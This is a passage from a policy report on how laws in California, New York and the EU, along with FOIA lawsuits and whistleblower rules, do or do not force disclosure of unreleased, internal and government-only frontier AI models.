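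California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, as he announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The allegations, which are unproven, concern what the company did with models during testing. A subpoena can demand particular records about this, whereas a company chooses what to include in its own summaries.

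No court is publicly known to have imposed a fine under SB 53. On 18 November, California announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Mandatory standards would go further than SB 53, which mostly requires companies to describe their own practices and follow them.

### New York and the European Union

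New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then rewrote much of it to match California's SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has had to file anything under it yet. Illinois has a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice.

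The EU's threshold is ten times lower, but its duties mostly depend on a developer "placing on the market" a general-purpose model. The act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble says that a model used purely for internal processes doesn't count as being on the market, as long as it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A company could argue that a model which only helps its researchers fits this description, but a regulator might answer that a model which writes most of a chatbot's code is essential to the chatbot. The question will matter more as companies use such models for more of their work.

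The EU can still learn of a model before its release. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, and they plan their computing far enough ahead to know this before training ends. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies to assess serious risks throughout development and to give the AI Office a detailed report around the time of release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

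These reports go to regulators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts them with the transparency reports that SB 53 requires developers to publish when they release a model. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced any fines under its rules for these models.

### Three months of internal use

Suppose a large developer's staff begin using a new model on 1 February 2027, and the company starts selling it in America and Europe on 1 May. The disclosures the laws require would depend on the model's size and on whether the company sells it at all.

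| Who learns | Over 10²⁶ operations, released in May | 5 × 10²⁵ operations, released in May | Over 10²⁶ operations, never released |
|---|---|---|---|
| California officials | A summary of any risk assessment, probably between February and May | Nothing required | Summaries for as long as staff use the model |
| EU AI Office | A notification, perhaps before February, and a full report around 1 May | The same | Probably nothing |
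| The public | A transparency report by 1 May | Nothing required | Nothing required |

New York's office should learn roughly as much as California's. Even in the first case, readers of the public report couldn't work out that the company had a three-month lead, because SB 53 requires the report to give the release date but not the date when staff began using the model. The report must also list the general restrictions on the model's use, but it needn't mention that some employees have a version without them.

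Whether SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report also depends on who receives the model. Giving it to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a company can send a model to CAISI or UK AISI without publishing anything. Giving it to even a few customers does count. If training Mythos Preview took more than 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic had to publish a report on it when the first Glasswing partners got access.

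### National security exemptions

Under SB 53, a company that further trains a covered model for an intelligence agency and delivers it has also deployed it. If the changes are substantial, the new version needs its own transparency report, but several exceptions in the act could leave that report nearly empty. The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so the company needn't assess what might go wrong in an authorised cyberattack. The company can also redact whatever national security requires. If the act strictly conflicts with the company's contract with a federal body, the contract prevails, so a secrecy clause might remove the duty to publish.

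Under the redaction rule, the company must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator with a subpoena could ask for it later. If a federal agency trained a model itself, California would have little power to demand anything, because a state generally can't regulate the federal government.

The EU's AI Act exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The public version of a model is therefore still covered even if an army uses the same weights. A version like Claude Gov, which only national security customers can use, would be exempt.

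Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, but intelligence agencies are exempt and the Pentagon doesn't have to list individual uses. These laws therefore reveal almost nothing about the versions described in the section on military and intelligence use. Most of what is known about Claude Gov's safeguards came out because Anthropic sued the government after their contract dispute.

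### The lawsuit over the federal framework

Around 1 August 2026, following the June executive order, the White House finished its voluntary scheme for checking new models but didn't publish it. On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) for the text, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the scheme. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 17 August that it had limited resources and would need more than 20 days, according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026).

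Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release models and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The group asked the court to order the agencies to hand over the records by the end of September because, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), their value was "measured in weeks".

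The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the administration then declined to produce the key documents. The refusal came on 30 October, 84 days after the request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter and the index that came with it, which lists each record without disclosing its contents. The agencies had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page:

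- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government claims that it is exempt on grounds of national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of official deliberations.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the record that the government cites on legal authority. It relies on the protection for deliberations here too.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails, naming the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. The government says that it drew these names from confidential customer lists.

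The earliest message in the index dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI began its restricted preview of GPT-5.6 and 36 days before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing customers before they had finished the rules for doing so. The last message is from 17 September, which suggests that the practice continued after the summer's emergencies. The index alone is good evidence for Protect Democracy's claim that the government decides who gets some models first, but it doesn't show that officials can stop a company from releasing a model to everyone.

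The government's case for withholding the framework is probably its weakest, since FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The government maintains that none of the 60 pages contains such a part. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that the tests themselves might need to be classified, but told The Daily Signal that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works" (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026). The case for withholding the partners' names is stronger, because a list of organisations with early access to a model that is good at hacking would help thieves.

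Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and none has been reported since. If Protect Democracy wins, the public may learn which models the framework covers and whether it restricts sharing them with other governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists both as unclear. Restrictions on sharing could affect UK AISI's tests of unreleased American models. The lawsuit is less likely to reveal the terms of CAISI's testing agreements, because Protect Democracy narrowed its request in September to the framework, the partners, the legal authority and the terms of a related clearinghouse, and the Commerce Department records in the case come from the department's export control bureau.

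Records requests are a slow way to learn about something that changes every few weeks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* notes that the federal backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer even simple requests. That is longer than the 63 days it took for the public to get a model comparable to Mythos Preview. FOIA also covers only records that an agency holds, so it can't be used to get a company's files on its internal models.

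Public records requests may work better for finding out how officials use AI, which changes less quickly than the models themselves. The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the military, is suing the Defense Department for records of how its senior leaders use generative AI, according to an announcement by the news organisation's lawyers, *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026).

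### Should the rules follow use instead of release?

In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Amos Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The Hugging Face attack and UK AISI's July incident, both in 2026, support his argument. In both cases the models were being tested and their users weren't members of the public, so a rule that applied only at public release wouldn't have prevented either incident.

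The usual objection is that reports on internal models would expose trade secrets. This is a serious concern if the reports are public, because a description of how a company's best unreleased model works would help its rivals. But SB 53 already keeps them confidential, and some facts would do less harm if disclosed than others. McCandlish conceded that publishing Anthropic's compute figures would hurt it competitively, but the company published them anyway because it thought the issue had become too important. The date when most employees got a new model would reveal much less about how to build one.

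Security is a better objection, because a state office that holds risk assessments for every leading company's unreleased models is an attractive target for spies, and the assessments may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed. California's legislature accepted this when it exempted the assessments from public records requests. The risk is a reason to keep the assessments short and guard them well, and perhaps to let officials read the most sensitive parts at the company's offices.

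Cost seems the weakest of the three objections for the largest developers, because they already write long risk reports and SB 53 lets them use a system card as their transparency report. Reporting would burden a small company more, so a law that drops the compute threshold would need another way to exempt small developers. When the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed SB 53, TechNet and other industry groups still opposed the bill unless it was amended, though some may not have had time to respond to recent changes.

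Confidential reporting has a cost of its own, which is that the public can't tell whether the officials are doing anything with what they read. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53's approach "trust but verify", since companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. They concede that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. (One of the study's writers has since joined the office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

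### What employees can report

An employee may know about a model that no report mentions. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

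The whistleblower chapter applies to more models than the rest of the act because it refers to foundation models, with no minimum compute. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore report a danger from one of its smaller models. But the chapter covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) attributes this narrow definition to late amendments. An engineer who trained a secret model, or a salesperson who arranged special access for an agency, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not necessarily of danger. Neither law is designed for disclosures to the press.

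The EU's AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025, and EU whistleblower protection has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. But an employee who reports an internal model may find that the company hasn't violated the Act, because it hasn't put the model on the market.

Whistleblowers have so far revealed very little publicly about internal versions. In the clearest case, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022, without the approval of the safety board that the two companies shared. Microsoft denied it at first and later confirmed it. The disclosure came about a year and a half after the test, when GPT-4 had long been on sale.

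No whistleblower is publicly known to have described the safeguards on a government version or exposed a hidden model much stronger than the public ones. That is weak evidence that no such model exists, particularly in classified work, where an employee who spoke to a reporter could go to prison. Some people may have reported confidentially through official channels. The attorney general's first annual report on SB 53 disclosures, due in 2027, will include anonymised figures but won't name the company or the model.
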